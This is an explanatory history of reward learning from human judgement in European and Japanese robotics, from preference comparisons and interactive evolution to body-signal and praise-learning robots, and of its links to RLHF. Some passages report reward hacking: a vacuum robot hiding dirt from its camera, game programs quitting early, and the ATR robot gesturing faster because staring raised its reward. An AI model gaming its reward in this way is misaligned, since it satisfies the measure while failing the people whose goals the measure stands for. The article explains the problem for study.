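# Learning rewards from human judgement in European and Japanese robotics, and what language-model alignment kept of it

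## Why robots needed people to judge their behaviour

Learning rewards from human judgement is a branch of machine learning in which a robot or program learns what to do from people's comparisons, ratings, praise or bodily reactions, instead of from a scoring formula a programmer wrote in advance. Its best-known use today is training language models, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Robotics and machine-learning groups in Germany, France, Britain and Japan were already building machines of this kind in the 2000s and 2010s, while North American groups worked on the same problem. A 2017 experiment applied the approach at a much larger scale. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces RLHF in its modern form to preference-based reinforcement learning, which dates from 2011 and uses comparisons in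 place of numerical rewards.

### Rewards written by hand

At each moment, a robot vacuum cleaner is in some situation (its position, its battery level, what its camera shows) and has to pick an action, such as driving forward, turning or switching on the suction. The rule it uses to pick is its policy. If it runs the policy for ten minutes, the recorded sequence of situations and actions is a trajectory. A reward function assigns numbers to what happens, such as plus one when a patch of dirt disappears and minus one for a collision. In reinforcement learning, the robot uses trial and error to look for the policy whose trajectories collect the largest total reward on average, usually with later rewards counting for a little less than early ones. It tries variations, records their totals, and shifts towards the actions that led to higher ones.

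The reward numbers define the whole task, and the robot has no other information about what its owner wants. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded once all the dirt is gone but detects dirt only through its camera. It can earn as much by covering the dirt as by removing it. Researchers call this reward hacking, and a better learning algorithm does not prevent it, because the robot has correctly found a policy that scores well. Kaufmann and colleagues list similar cases from simulations and games, including programs that quit a game early to avoid losing points.

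Wirth and colleagues name three more difficulties. First, a reward given only when the whole house is clean gives a robot that is just starting to learn almost nothing to learn from, so designers add smaller rewards to guide it, which they then have to balance against the goal. Second, some events should never happen, such as the death of a patient in their cancer-treatment example, but an infinitely negative reward breaks the standard algorithms, so somebody has to make up a finite number instead. Third, most tasks have several aims. An owner wants the cleaning to be fast, quiet and thorough, but seldom knows how many extra minutes they would accept for a quieter motor, so the designer tries different weights for these aims and looks at what the robot does.

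A designer who adjusts reward weights is already judging the robot's behaviour by eye and translating that judgement into numbers. The researchers in this history wanted to use the judgement directly.

### What each kind of teaching demands

*Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) orders the ways of conveying a goal to a robot by how much expertise they require of the teacher, the person whose feedback the robot learns from. Writing rewards requires the most, followed by demonstrating, correcting, and ranking two demonstrations. The paper leaves out ratings, which fit most naturally between correcting and ranking.

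| The teacher supplies | The teacher must be able to | The robot must then |
|---|---|---|
| A reward for each situation | Put the goal into numbers and foresee how a learner might exploit them | Find the policy that earns most |
| A demonstration | Perform the task well | Imitate it, or infer the goal behind it |
| A correction | Improve on a trajectory the robot has produced | Generalise from the improvement |
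| A rating | Put a number on one trajectory and keep the scale steady | Predict ratings for behaviour nobody has rated |
| A comparison | Tell which of two trajectories is better | Infer the goal and find behaviour worth showing next |

The last two columns show that feedback requiring less knowledge from the teacher leaves more for the robot to infer. Comparing whole trajectories is the clearest example. A person can watch two cleaning runs and prefer the smooth one to the jerky one without knowing how the robot works, whereas judging a single turn of the wheels requires knowing where that turn will lead. But a preference between two ten-minute runs doesn't identify which actions made one better, so the robot has to divide the credit among hundreds of them. Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could handle two runs that started from different situations.

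A comparison gives the learner very little information, at most one bit if the only answers are "this one" and "that one". Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, in *Interactive Robot Education*, count this as an advantage because they ask the expert for only a few bits. But the learner may need many answers, and people tire. Researchers are therefore interested in active querying, which lets the learner choose its questions so that it needs to ask only a few.

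Ratings seem more informative than rankings because they give the order of the items and also indicate the size of the gaps between them. Wirth and colleagues doubted whether people can convey that extra information reliably. The doubt is reasonable, since few people could say what separates a 62 from a 63 on a scale of 100.

The order of the ladder is based on argument, not on trials in which the same people tried each kind of teaching. Wirth and colleagues say only that trajectory comparisons are "arguably" the least demanding. For a task such as closing a drawer, showing the robot what to do may well be easier than judging a long series of failed attempts.

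Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain demonstrations of good behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning is given the reward function and looks for good behaviour. It assumes that the demonstrator is at least approximately maximising some internal reward, so the demonstrated trajectory counts as better than the alternatives. However, many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, because it makes every policy equally good. Kaufmann and colleagues add that the method needs good demonstrations, that it struggles to outperform the demonstrator, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. With comparisons, the robot produces the behaviour and the person only judges it, so a teacher who could never perform the task can still recognise an improvement.

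### From choices to scores

A pile of choices is not yet something a robot can maximise. Many systems therefore assume that the teacher attaches a score, called a utility, to each trajectory and usually picks the one with the higher score. The Bradley–Terry model turns this into a formula. If trajectory A has score a and trajectory B has score b, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b))).

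If A and B have equal scores, the model predicts a 50% chance that the person prefers A. That chance rises to 62% if A is ahead by 0.5, and to 88% if A is ahead by 2. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score doesn't change the predictions. Differences also add up. If A is 0.5 ahead of B and B is 2 ahead of C, then A is 2.5 ahead of C, and the model predicts a 92% chance that the person prefers A to C, even if nobody has compared the two.

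In practice, the choices are known and the scores are not, so the usual approach is to find the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The standard procedure for this dates from the 1920s and, according to *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026), always reaches the answer, though sometimes slowly. It needs a reasonably mixed record. An item that has won every comparison gets an infinite score, because no finite score fits its record as well.

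The formula assumes that people rarely make mistakes when one option is much better and often do when two are close. Akrour and colleagues saw this as a practical problem at the end of training, when the robot shows the teacher two good runs and the teacher easily picks the wrong one. Judging is also hard at the start, when everything the robot does looks equally hopeless. In either phase, a discouraged teacher may give inconsistent answers, which lead to worse demonstrations.

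The model makes two further assumptions that a real teacher can break. It places every trajectory on a single scale, so it cannot represent someone who consistently prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It also treats each answer as independent of the others once the scores are fixed, which is unlikely to hold for someone making dozens of comparisons in one afternoon.

### Breeding designs by eye

Engineers were using human judgement in place of a scoring formula well before the term "preference-based reinforcement learning" existed. Evolutionary computation is a search method modelled on breeding. A program generates a batch of candidate designs, scores them with a fitness function, keeps the best, mixes and mutates them, and repeats. In interactive evolutionary computation, a person scores the candidates instead of the fitness function.

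Herdy (1996), in *Evolution strategies with subjective selection*, treated wrong choices by the human judge as unavoidable noise and looked for breeding strategies that would work despite them. He used modest test problems, such as mixing coloured liquids to match a target colour and adjusting a rectangle and a polygon on a screen. A coffee study followed, published in 1997 according to Takagi (2001), *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*. Three professional tasters from a Berlin roasting company judged blends of five kinds of bean to match the taste of a target coffee. The search found a recipe that the tasters could not distinguish from the target, and nobody had to write down what the coffee tasted like.

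Takagi, who worked at the Kyushu Institute of Design in Japan, surveyed about 250 papers. The largest group, with 42 entries, covers art and animation, while control and robotics has 14. The robot studies are few but close to the later work. In one, children bred controllers for Lego robots by picking the ones that moved in the most interesting way, and got results from nine robots in five to seven generations. Another searched for robot-arm movements that would not frighten a person working alongside, which are easy to recognise but very hard to specify with a formula.

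Human fatigue was the main obstacle. Takagi put the usual limit at 10 or 20 generations, far fewer than an unattended program could run. Rating on a coarser scale of five or seven levels tired people less, and simulations showed that the lost precision hardly mattered within so few generations. Takagi later favoured paired comparisons, arguing that they cause less fatigue and reach a good design sooner.

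A different remedy anticipated the reward model, an estimate of the reward function learned from human feedback. Researchers training a miniature robot to avoid obstacles first had a user judge its driving. They then built a model of the user's judgements and used it in place of the user in a second phase. In basic interactive evolution, by contrast, the person must look at every candidate, and the program keeps no record of the person's preferences except the designs that survived.

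### Who did the work, and who learned from whom

Most of the European and Japanese groups worked at universities or public institutes, and much of their money came from governments. The French group, at Orsay near Paris, belonged jointly to the national computer-science institute Inria, the research council CNRS and Université Paris-Sud. Its robot work was part of Symbrion, a European swarm-robot project that ran from 2008 to 2013, according to Sebag (2013), *Robotic modelling of the teacher's values and mistakes*. In Germany, the Technical University of Darmstadt had research on both learning from preferences and robot learning. British researchers worked on dialogue systems. In Japan, the public grants database KAKEN records a small grant of 2.7 million yen for a project on interactive evolutionary computation between 2001 and 2003. The 2017 experiment came instead from the AI laboratories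 OpenAI and DeepMind.

Similar methods do not establish that one group learned from another. An idea counts as inherited if a chain of citations or people connects the later work to the earlier, and as parallel if only the mathematics matches. Ernst Zermelo published the formula for the Bradley–Terry model in 1928 to rate chess players, and Bradley and Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) recounts this history and collects about two dozen ways of arriving at the model, from axioms about rational choice to the rules of playground games. The best-known alternative, the Thurstone–Mosteller model, uses a slightly different curve and usually gives almost the same fit. Two laboratories that both use such a curve may never have read each other's work. Similarly, Kaufmann and colleagues credit two teams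 with independently introducing preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011.

Riad Akrour is one link between the Orsay group and Darmstadt. He took his doctorate with the Orsay group in 2014 and then, according to *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback* (Akrour, 2024), spent more than six years at Darmstadt. His stated topic there was different, but the 2017 survey he wrote with Darmstadt colleagues shows that he brought learning from preferences with him.

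The influence of inverse reinforcement learning on RLHF is harder to judge. It is closely related to learning a reward model, yet Lambert observes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the RLHF literature rarely mentions it, and attributes this to RLHF having become workable through engineering. The lack of mentions is weak evidence either way, since researchers do not cite everything they have absorbed.

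In *Programmation*, a talk on the history of programming, Sebag (2015) lists Herdy's work with coffee tasters in Berlin (which she dates to 1996) first in a sequence that leads to her own group's robots. The Orsay researchers therefore knew of Herdy's work by 2015. It is less clear whether that work influenced their robots, because in 2014 Akrour and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, Eric Brochu and colleagues were the first to investigate such a scheme, in 2007, with a system for tuning computer-generated images.

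## A Japanese robot that adapted to people's body signals

In 2005, researchers at ATR, a research institute near Kyoto, tried to teach a robot with feedback that people gave without meaning to, whereas Herdy's coffee tasters and the children who bred Lego robots knew that they were judging something. *Robot Behavior Adaptation for Human-Robot Interaction based on Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Mitsunaga, Smith and colleagues, 2005) describes how the team used people's small body movements to adjust how close the robot stood to a person, how much it looked at them, and how it timed its gestures. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications funded the work, and the team published a longer account in 2008.

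People constantly make such adjustments to each other. Someone who feels crowded steps back, and someone who feels stared at looks away. In a Japanese-language version of the paper, Mitsunaga, Smith and colleagues (2006) described this as mostly subconscious and proposed that a robot should do the same. In the 2008 account, they explained that they avoided deliberate feedback because it might interfere with the interaction the robot was meant to improve. Deliberate feedback would also be hard to give, since few people could say how many centimetres away they want a robot to stand.

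### What the robot could change

Robovie II was a wheeled humanoid roughly a metre tall, with a movable head and arms. In the experiment it performed ten behaviours of about ten seconds each, including hugging, shaking hands, playing rock-paper-scissors and asking whether it was cute. Eight people first stood wherever felt right for each behaviour, and the researchers used their choices to sort the behaviours into three groups by distance. The robot used the same distance for every behaviour in a group. It could learn only those three distances and three other settings.

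| Setting | What it controlled | Starting value | Size of one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate distance | Gap between foreheads in behaviours such as the hug | 50 cm | 15 cm |
| Personal distance | The same gap in behaviours such as the handshake | 80 cm | 15 cm |
| Social distance | The same gap in behaviours such as a thank-you speech | 100 cm | 15 cm |
| Gaze | Share of each five-second cycle spent looking at the person's face | 70% | 10 percentage points |
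| Delay | Time between speaking and starting the gesture | 0.17 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| Speed | Pace of the gesture, where 1 is the pace its designers gave it | 1.0 | 0.1 |

### A fixed formula for comfort

After each behaviour, the program calculated a reward:

reward = 500 × (share of the time the person looked at the robot) − 0.2 × (millimetres the person moved).

If a woman looks at the robot for 80% of a handshake and shifts her feet by 300 millimetres, the reward is 400 − 60 = 340. The reward falls to 300 − 160 = 140 if she looks at it for only 60% of the next handshake and moves 800 millimetres.

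Twelve cameras tracked reflective markers on the person's forehead and shoulders to within about a millimetre. The program filtered out small, rapid swaying before adding up the movement. It counted the person as looking at the robot whenever their head pointed within ten degrees of the robot's face. It did not track their eyes, so it also counted someone who faced the robot but looked past it.

Some evidence supported the choice of signals. In 2003, Kanda and Ishiguro, two of the ATR researchers, had found with other colleagues that people with a good impression of a robot tended to face it and move about less. The team also thought people would naturally look away from gestures that were tediously slow or too fast to follow. They put movement and gaze on a comparable scale and, for simplicity, weighted them equally. With these weights, 2.5 metres of movement cancels out the reward for looking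 at the robot the whole time.

The designers had therefore decided what comfort looks like before any participant arrived. During a session only the six settings changed, and the formula stayed fixed. The robot vacuum cleaner worked the same way, but with a dirt sensor instead of a person's body signals. The program had no reward model, because it did not estimate what a particular person's movements meant.

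### Ten trials, then one update

The learning procedure came from Texas, where Kohl and Stone had used it to make Sony's robot dog, the Aibo, walk faster (*Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning for Fast Quadrupedal Locomotion*, 2004). It is a policy-gradient method, which means it adjusts a policy step by step in the direction that raises the reward. One round of the ATR version went as follows.

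1. The program makes ten variants of the current settings. In each variant it randomly raises every setting by one step, lowers it by one step or leaves it alone.
2. The robot carries out one behaviour with each variant, and the program records the ten rewards.
3. For each setting, the program works out three average rewards: one for the variants that raised it, one for those that lowered it, and one for those that left it alone.
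4. If leaving the setting alone gave the best average, its adjustment is zero. Otherwise the adjustment is the average for raising it minus the average for lowering it.
5. The program scales the six adjustments together so that every update has the same overall size, converts each into that setting's own units, and adds them to the current settings.

Setting j changes by η × εⱼ × Aⱼ / |A|, where η is a constant, εⱼ is the step size for that setting, Aⱼ is its adjustment and |A| is the length of the vector of all six adjustments. Suppose variants with faster gestures averaged 340, slower ones 260 and unchanged ones 300. The adjustment for speed is then 340 − 260 = 80. If the adjustment for gaze is −60 and the other four are zero, |A| is 100. With η equal to 1, speed rises by 0.8 of a step, from 1.0 to 1.08, and gaze falls by 0.6 of a step, from 70% to 64%.

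The procedure was appealing because it was fast. It searches only near the current settings, so it can get stuck at a combination that is better than similar ones but poor overall. A method that explores the full range of settings is more likely to find the best combination, but it takes far longer than anyone will spend with a robot.

People's reactions are also a much noisier measure than the stopwatch used for the robot dogs. Kohl and Stone tested fifteen variants in each round, ran each one three times, and had their dogs cross the field about a thousand times in three hours. The ATR robot tried each variant once. One reward might come from a hug and the next from rock-paper-scissors, so the settings explained only part of the difference between them. Each behaviour also used only one of the three distances, so for any given distance, many of the ten rewards gave no information.

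### How well it fitted twelve people

Fifteen people, most of them aged 20 to 25, each spent about half an hour with the robot in a space of 4.5 by 3.5 metres. The researchers asked them to relax and behave naturally, and required only that they stay in view of the cameras. Afterwards each participant stood at the distance they liked best for a hug, a handshake and the thank-you speech, and the researchers moved the robot nearer and farther to find the range of distances the person would accept. For gaze, delay and speed, participants chose from low, medium and high versions. The researchers then compared twelve participants' preferences with the robot's average settings in the last quarter of the session. They left out the other three for reasons discussed below.

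The researchers reported that the settings reached suitable values for most of the twelve participants after 15 to 20 minutes, or about ten updates. That summary is generous, because eight of the twelve ended with at least one setting well away from their stated preference. The results also varied between settings.

- **Intimate distance** ended, on average, within about 1.1 steps of the preferred value, or some 16 cm. At least one person found the final distance unacceptable.
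- **Personal distance** missed by more, but people accepted a range about three steps (45 cm) wide.
- **Social distance** also missed by more. The acceptable range was about five steps (75 cm), and all but one participant ended inside it.
- **Gaze** ended within about 11 percentage points on average.
- **Delay** ended within about a third of a second, and several people hardly minded what it was.
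- **Speed** ended within about 0.11 of the preferred pace on average, although it was badly wrong for some individuals.

It is hard to tell how much of this fit came from learning. The researchers acknowledged that the starting values were already fairly close to what people wanted, and all fifteen participants met a robot that adapted, so there was no comparison group with fixed settings. The timing is more informative. The settings converged in four or five updates when someone with the formula in mind reacted consistently to the robot. Ordinary participants needed about ten, and some of their settings had not converged after fifteen or twenty, probably in part because people react differently to the same thing at different times.

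Participants' opinions did not always match the measurements. Three people got settings close to their preferences and felt that the robot behaved appropriately. All three enjoyed themselves and treated it much as they would a person. Two more liked the robot even though some of its settings were far off. Five complained about settings that had failed to converge. One felt that Robovie disliked them and was trying to act normally.

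The remaining participant complained that the robot stood too close, although its distances were near the ones this person had chosen. The researchers suspected that its gesture speed was the cause. They had measured the preferred distances at the normal pace, but the robot had learned to gesture faster for this participant, and people may want more room when a robot waves its arms quickly. If so, the right distance depends on the robot's other settings, and there is no single correct distance to compare it with.

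### Discomfort that the formula missed

The three people the researchers excluded did not turn away or change position, whether or not the robot's behaviour suited them. They told the robot or the experimenter what they thought, or showed it on their faces. The robot had a microphone, but the reward formula did not include words or facial expressions. If someone had stood still, faced the robot and complained, the robot would have received close to the maximum of 500 points.

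The formula did not work at all for one in five participants. Leaving these people out makes sense for testing whether the procedure can tune a robot once the signals are reliable, but it gives a poor estimate of how the robot would do with a stranger, because nobody knows beforehand who will step back and who will say something.

Movement and gaze are proxies, measurable stand-ins for something the designers could not measure directly. The evidence for them was a tendency across a group, which may not hold for an individual. The tendency can also fail because the robot is learning. One of the twelve participants tended to stare at the robot when it moved too fast. Staring raised the reward, so the program made the gestures even faster, which is a small-scale example of reward hacking. The participant later said that the speed was wrong.

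With another participant, the robot stood too close during hugs at every distance it tried, and the person reacted in much the same way each time. The procedure learns from differences in comfort, so the averages gave the program no indication of which way to adjust the distance.

The team suggested other signals a robot could use, such as loud footsteps, a jiggling leg or a facial expression. With these, the robot might have detected some of what the three excluded people were showing. But people can smile out of politeness, and someone has to choose a weight for each added signal.

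Better sensors haven't solved the problem. Kushina, Watanabe and colleagues (2025), in *SensHRPS*, asked 19 people wearing eye-tracking glasses to chat with a tall humanoid called Ameca at four distances, from 2 metres down to half a metre. Their best model was right 67% of the time about whether a person outside its training data was comfortable. The type of model that had worked best in an earlier experiment on conversations between people was right only 53% of the time with the robot. The most useful signal with the robot was the smallest pupil size, whereas in the earlier experiment it was the pattern of gaze points. Everyone started at the far position and moved closer, so some of the changes may reflect growing familiarity or boredom. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that people show discomfort to a robot as they would to another person.

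### What the design took for granted

The robot served one person at a time, so it never had to balance one person's comfort against another's. It learned while that person was using it. A bad setting lasted about ten seconds, and the person's reaction to it went into the next update.

Physical safety did not depend on the reward. The robot would not come closer than 15 cm, and contact with an obstacle stopped its wheels. For one participant, the intimate distance fell to that 15 cm limit. With these protections, a mistake would probably have caused no more than half an hour of awkwardness.

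The program used ten rewards for each update and then collected ten new ones, rather than building up a dataset of reactions. ATR's design saved each person's final settings so that a returning visitor would not have to start again, and it could give a newcomer the settings of somebody with a similar face and height. But it kept no collection of judgements that could train another robot or that an outsider could inspect.

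People for whom the adaptation went well tended not to mention that the robot had changed. The researchers took this as a sign that good adaptation may go unnoticed, as it does between people. The drawback is that people who don't know they are teaching the robot cannot object to doing so. The same problem arose later when companies trained chatbots on their users' reactions.

### Later uses of the idea

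Social robotics kept the idea of learning from people's reactions. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, a 2020 survey, discusses the ATR study alongside a robot exercise coach that adjusted its distance, its speed and what it said. According to the survey, the coach's reward came from the number of exercises the user completed. This reward is easier to defend than a formula for comfort, because the purpose of the session was to do the exercises, but it would not show that a user was miserable.

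More recent researchers have changed both the signal and how it is interpreted. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) describes a system that turns decoded brain signals into rewards. In a simulation where a robot arm had to move objects around obstacles, these rewards worked much better than a reward given only rarely and about as well as a detailed handwritten one. But a simulated arm with a clear task is an easier test than a hug, because everyone can agree on whether the object arrived.

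In *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bu, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) credit earlier work with showing that robots can adapt to body signals in controlled experiments. They wanted to avoid the data collection and reinforcement learning which that work required. They drove a rubbish-bin robot around a university café for five days, approached people 106 times, and gave short video clips of the encounters to a model that interprets images and text. Such clips can be ambiguous, since somebody who keeps eating lunch as the robot approaches may be ignoring it on purpose or may not have noticed it. When five readings of the same clip disagreed too much, the system postponed its decision and kept watching for clearer cues. The ATR formula had no way to postpone a decision, because it turned every reaction into a number that was used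 as if it were correct.

A link from the ATR study to language-model alignment is much harder to find. Robot-learning researchers cited the study as an example of policy-gradient methods on a real machine, and a team at the Japanese telecommunications company NTT cited it in work on quiz agents that adapted to their users. The 2017 experiment that scaled up learning from comparisons does not cite it, although it does cite a different Japanese project, on dialogue. The 2017 method also lacks the study's central idea, because it learned the reward from people who knew they were comparing two clips. On that evidence, the ATR robot probably belongs to a parallel line of work and is not an ancestor of RLHF.

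## Robots that had to learn what praise and correction mean

The ATR robot applied the same comfort formula to everybody, and it failed for people who expressed discomfort in other ways. With deliberate feedback, a teacher who says "good" presumably means it, but the robot still has to recognise the sound as praise and interpret the moments when the teacher says nothing. Groups in Tokyo, Bordeaux and Plymouth each built a system that dropped a common assumption about feedback. Their papers do not cite one another's work, but all three groups cite Thomaz and Breazeal, two American researchers who had studied how ordinary people reward a learning machine.

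### Praise in the teacher's own words

The easiest way to make feedback clear is to fix the signals in advance, such as a touch on the head for praise and a touch on the back for blame. Austermann (2010), in *Learning to Understand Multimodal Commands and Feedback for Human-Robot Interaction*, tried this with four students directing an AIBO robot dog to deliver coloured bricks. An operator controlled the dog and had it make some mistakes. Only 19 of the students' 44 responses followed the touch rule exactly. In 17 they added something, usually a spoken phrase, and in eight they replaced the touch. Letting each student choose their own signals beforehand hardly helped, with only 23 of 48 responses matching those choices.

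The rule also made the students respond less. When they could react however they liked, they responded to 96% of the dog's mistakes and 48% of its good actions, compared with 81% and 35% when they were limited to touch. Four people are too few to make these percentages precise, but none of the four managed to keep to a code with just two signals. (Developers of language models later relied on written instructions to keep paid labellers consistent.)

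Austermann and Yamada (2009), in *Learning to Understand Expressions of Approval and Disapproval through Game-Based Training Tasks*, let people respond naturally and had the robot adapt to them. To learn what a phrase means, a robot needs examples of the phrase paired with its meaning. The researchers obtained these by staging games in which the robot dog AIBO was given the correct moves in advance. In one game, a person taught the dog to choose, from a row of six pictures, the one that matched a sample. The dog could pick the right picture to elicit praise or a wrong one to elicit blame. It made fewer mistakes as the game went on, which gave the person the impression that the teaching was working.

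The games took place on a large screen because AIBO could not handle real objects reliably. If it had dropped something without noticing, it would have learned to interpret the person's complaint as praise.

Ten students and employees of the National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo, aged 23 to 47, took part. They played the picture game, a card-matching game and Connect Four with the dog, and also taught it commands such as "sit down". Participants rated the dog's understanding of their feedback at 4.7 out of 5 in the picture game, although it understood none of it, and at 4.2 in the command task, where a human operator controlled the dog and responded to them.

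Their 2,409 pieces of feedback show why a fixed vocabulary would have worked badly. Speech made up 78% and touch 21%, with hardly any gestures. The average participant used about 12 expressions for praise and 13 for blame. One person used a single expression for each, while another used around 30. Eight of the ten had the same favourite word for blame, *chigau* ("wrong"), but favourite words of praise varied much more. But individuals were fairly repetitive, and each person's six most frequent expressions covered 89% of what they said. A robot could therefore learn one person's habits from fairly few examples.

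The learning had two stages. First, the program grouped similar signals without knowing what they meant. It compared each new utterance with the ones it had already modelled, and created a new model if none fitted well. It grouped tone of voice separately, using pitch and loudness, and sorted touches by their location and duration. Then it linked each group to praise or blame with a formula that Rescorla and Wagner had published in 1972 to describe how animals learn associations. With the learning rates combined into one number, the formula is

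change in a signal's strength = learning rate × (1 − combined strength of the signals).

With a learning rate of 0.2, the link between "well done" and praise rises from 0 to 0.2 the first time a man says it after a good move. The second time, it rises by 0.2 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.16, to 0.36. If he always pats the dog's head as well, and the link between the pat and praise has already reached 0.8, a new phrase said with the pat gains only 0.2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.04. The program therefore relies mainly on signals that have proved dependable. A link weakens when praise comes without that signal, so the program can recover from occasional misunderstandings and changes of habit.

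Austermann and Yamada trained the program separately for each person, then tested it on feedback from that person that it had not been trained on. It distinguished praise from blame correctly 96% of the time on average, whereas always guessing "praise" would have been right about 55% of the time. Accuracy was 88% with touch alone and about 84% with either words or tone alone. Austermann reports that words and touch together reached 90%. Adding tone and using the state of the game to help group the signals raised accuracy to 96%, but with only ten participants, this increase was not statistically significant.

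All this processing took place after the sessions. AIBO did not then learn a new task from the feedback it could now interpret, so the experiment did not test whether 96% accuracy is enough for reinforcement learning.

The method does not assume that everybody praises in the same way, but it still needs a training game in which the robot knows which moves are good and the person agrees. When participants were unsure, as in Connect Four, they gave little feedback, and some of it was as tentative as "Is this good?", which is hard to use as an example of either praise or blame.

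What one robot learns about a person's praise may also not carry over to another robot. In a later study, 16 employees of Honda's research institute in Japan taught household commands to either the robot dog AIBO or a child-sized humanoid. Five of the six people with AIBO used touch as feedback, compared with one of the ten with the humanoid. People often thanked the humanoid but tended to tell the dog it had done well. In her acknowledgements, Austermann thanks the National Institute of Informatics for a scholarship and the Honda institute for making experiments there possible.

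### Learning the task and the signals together

AIBO could learn what praise sounded like because it already knew the right moves. Most learning robots do the reverse, using feedback whose meaning they know to find the right moves. In 2013, Grizou, Lopes and Oudeyer at Inria Bordeaux, working with colleagues in Spain and Switzerland, found a way for a robot to learn both when it starts out knowing neither. This is difficult because the robot needs the task to interpret the feedback and the feedback to identify the task. An earlier version from 2011 had needed a few signals with known meanings to get started.

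In *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions* (2014), Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues gave a robot a list of possible tasks and told it that every signal meant either "correct" or "incorrect".

1. For each task on the list, the program works out which of its past actions would have been correct if that were the real task. It labels the teacher's signals accordingly.
2. It builds a model of what "correct" and "incorrect" signals look like under those labels. It leaves out one signal at a time and checks how well the model built from the others predicts it.
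3. It favours the task whose labels give the best predictions.

The score for a task is the product of these predictions:

score(task) = ∏ᵢ p(signal i | situation i, action i, task, all the other signals).

If the program has guessed the right task, signals that sound or look alike will mostly have the same label. A wrong guess gives more of these similar signals different labels, which makes the predictions worse. The program accepts a task once its score is more than nine times that of every other task.

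Consider a robot in a T-shaped corridor whose teacher wants it to reach the left end of the crossbar. She hums a high note when a move is right and a low note when it is wrong. The robot's program specifies that the goal is one of the two ends, but not which one, or what either note means. After four moves, the robot has the following record.

| Move | Note | Label if the goal is on the left | Label if the goal is on the right |
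|---|---|---|---|
| Left along the crossbar | High | Correct | Incorrect |
| Right along the crossbar | Low | Incorrect | Correct |
| Up the stem | High | Correct | Correct |
| Down the stem | Low | Incorrect | Incorrect |

If the goal is on the left, the high note always means "correct" and the low note always means "incorrect". If the goal is on the right, each note has meant "correct" once and "incorrect" once. The left-hand goal explains the record much better, so the robot has learned the goal and the meaning of the notes at the same time.

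The first two rows alone do not show which end the teacher wants, because they fit both a teacher who wants the left end and uses high notes for approval and a teacher who wants the right end and uses low notes for approval. The last two rows alone do not show it either, because both goals give them the same labels. If the robot could only move left or right in a straight corridor with a goal at each end, more feedback of the same kind would never show which goal the teacher wanted.

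The robot therefore has to choose actions that help it tell the tasks apart. Grizou and colleagues had it favour moves for which the teacher's expected signal differed between the likely tasks. This is a form of active querying in which the robot's moves serve as the queries. In simulations, a robot that headed for the most likely goal rarely collected enough evidence to identify it. Once the robot has identified a task, it can confidently label all the past signals and use them as examples when the teacher moves on to another task.

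The group's most demanding tests used brain signals. Electrodes on the scalp can pick up a different response when a person sees a machine make a mistake than when they see it move correctly. The difference is faint and varies between people, so a system usually needs 30 to 40 minutes of calibration, during which the person watches moves already known to be right or wrong. Even then, it classifies only about 80% of the responses correctly.

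Grizou and colleagues fed signals recorded in an earlier study to a simulated agent on a five-by-five grid, where any square could be the goal. They compared their method with systems that first calibrated on 200, 300 or 400 examples. In one run with signals of typical quality, their agent identified its first goal at step 85 and its second at step 134, while a system calibrating for 400 steps would still have been collecting examples. With the clearest signals, it completed about 20 tasks in 500 steps.

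The new method was also more reliable, partly because it could wait for more evidence. The first task it settled on was always the right one, whereas the calibrated systems were right between 23% and 76% of the time, depending on the quality of the signals and the length of calibration. In a separate test with artificial signals so poor that a calibrated classifier got only 50% to 60% of them right, the new method had not reached a decision after 500 steps. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method, because the calibrated systems never updated their interpretation after calibration. A system that used a short calibration and then kept learning would have been a stronger competitor.

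Recordings cannot show how a person reacts to the robot's own mistakes. *Calibration-Free BCI Based Control* (Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues, 2014) reported live experiments in which four people used their brain signals to guide an agent to a target in a virtual world without first calibrating the system. This is good evidence that the method can work outside a simulation, but four people are too few to show how often it would fail.

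The method does not assume that somebody has defined the signals beforehand, but it needs a complete list of possible tasks. If the teacher wants something that is not on the list, the program can at best choose the closest match. Neighbouring goals are also hard to tell apart because they call for nearly the same moves. A larger set of meanings, such as "go left" and "go up", requires more examples.

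Another assumption is that a signal keeps its meaning. Grizou and colleagues pointed out that people may change how they teach if they think a robot has misunderstood them, and that brain responses can depend on how often the robot makes mistakes. Ten years later, *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (2024) still described why people's teaching changes as under-explored. The Bordeaux group also left open whether people want to invent their own signals, or would be more efficient if they were told which button to press.

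The 2014 work on unlabelled instructions had mostly public funding. Its acknowledgements list Inria, the regional council of Aquitaine, the European Research Council grant EXPLORERS and the EU project 3rd Hand, along with Spanish national and regional support.

### Correction before the action

Even a robot that understands blame perfectly can learn from it only after doing something wrong, which may be unacceptable when the robot works with children or patients. Researchers at Plymouth University developed a method called SPARC, in which the robot shows the teacher what it is about to do and the teacher can change it. Senft, Baxter and colleagues (2017), in *Supervised Autonomy for Online Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, compare it to predictive text, which suggests a word but leaves the choice to the writer.

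In their experiment, the robot kept a score for each action in each situation. It chose the action with the highest score, looked at the object or place involved, and waited two seconds. If the teacher did nothing, the robot performed the action and received a reward of 0.25. If the teacher clicked on something else, the robot did that instead and received a reward of 0.5. The rejected action got no reward. Teachers never had to give a rating, because the program inferred approval from what they allowed.

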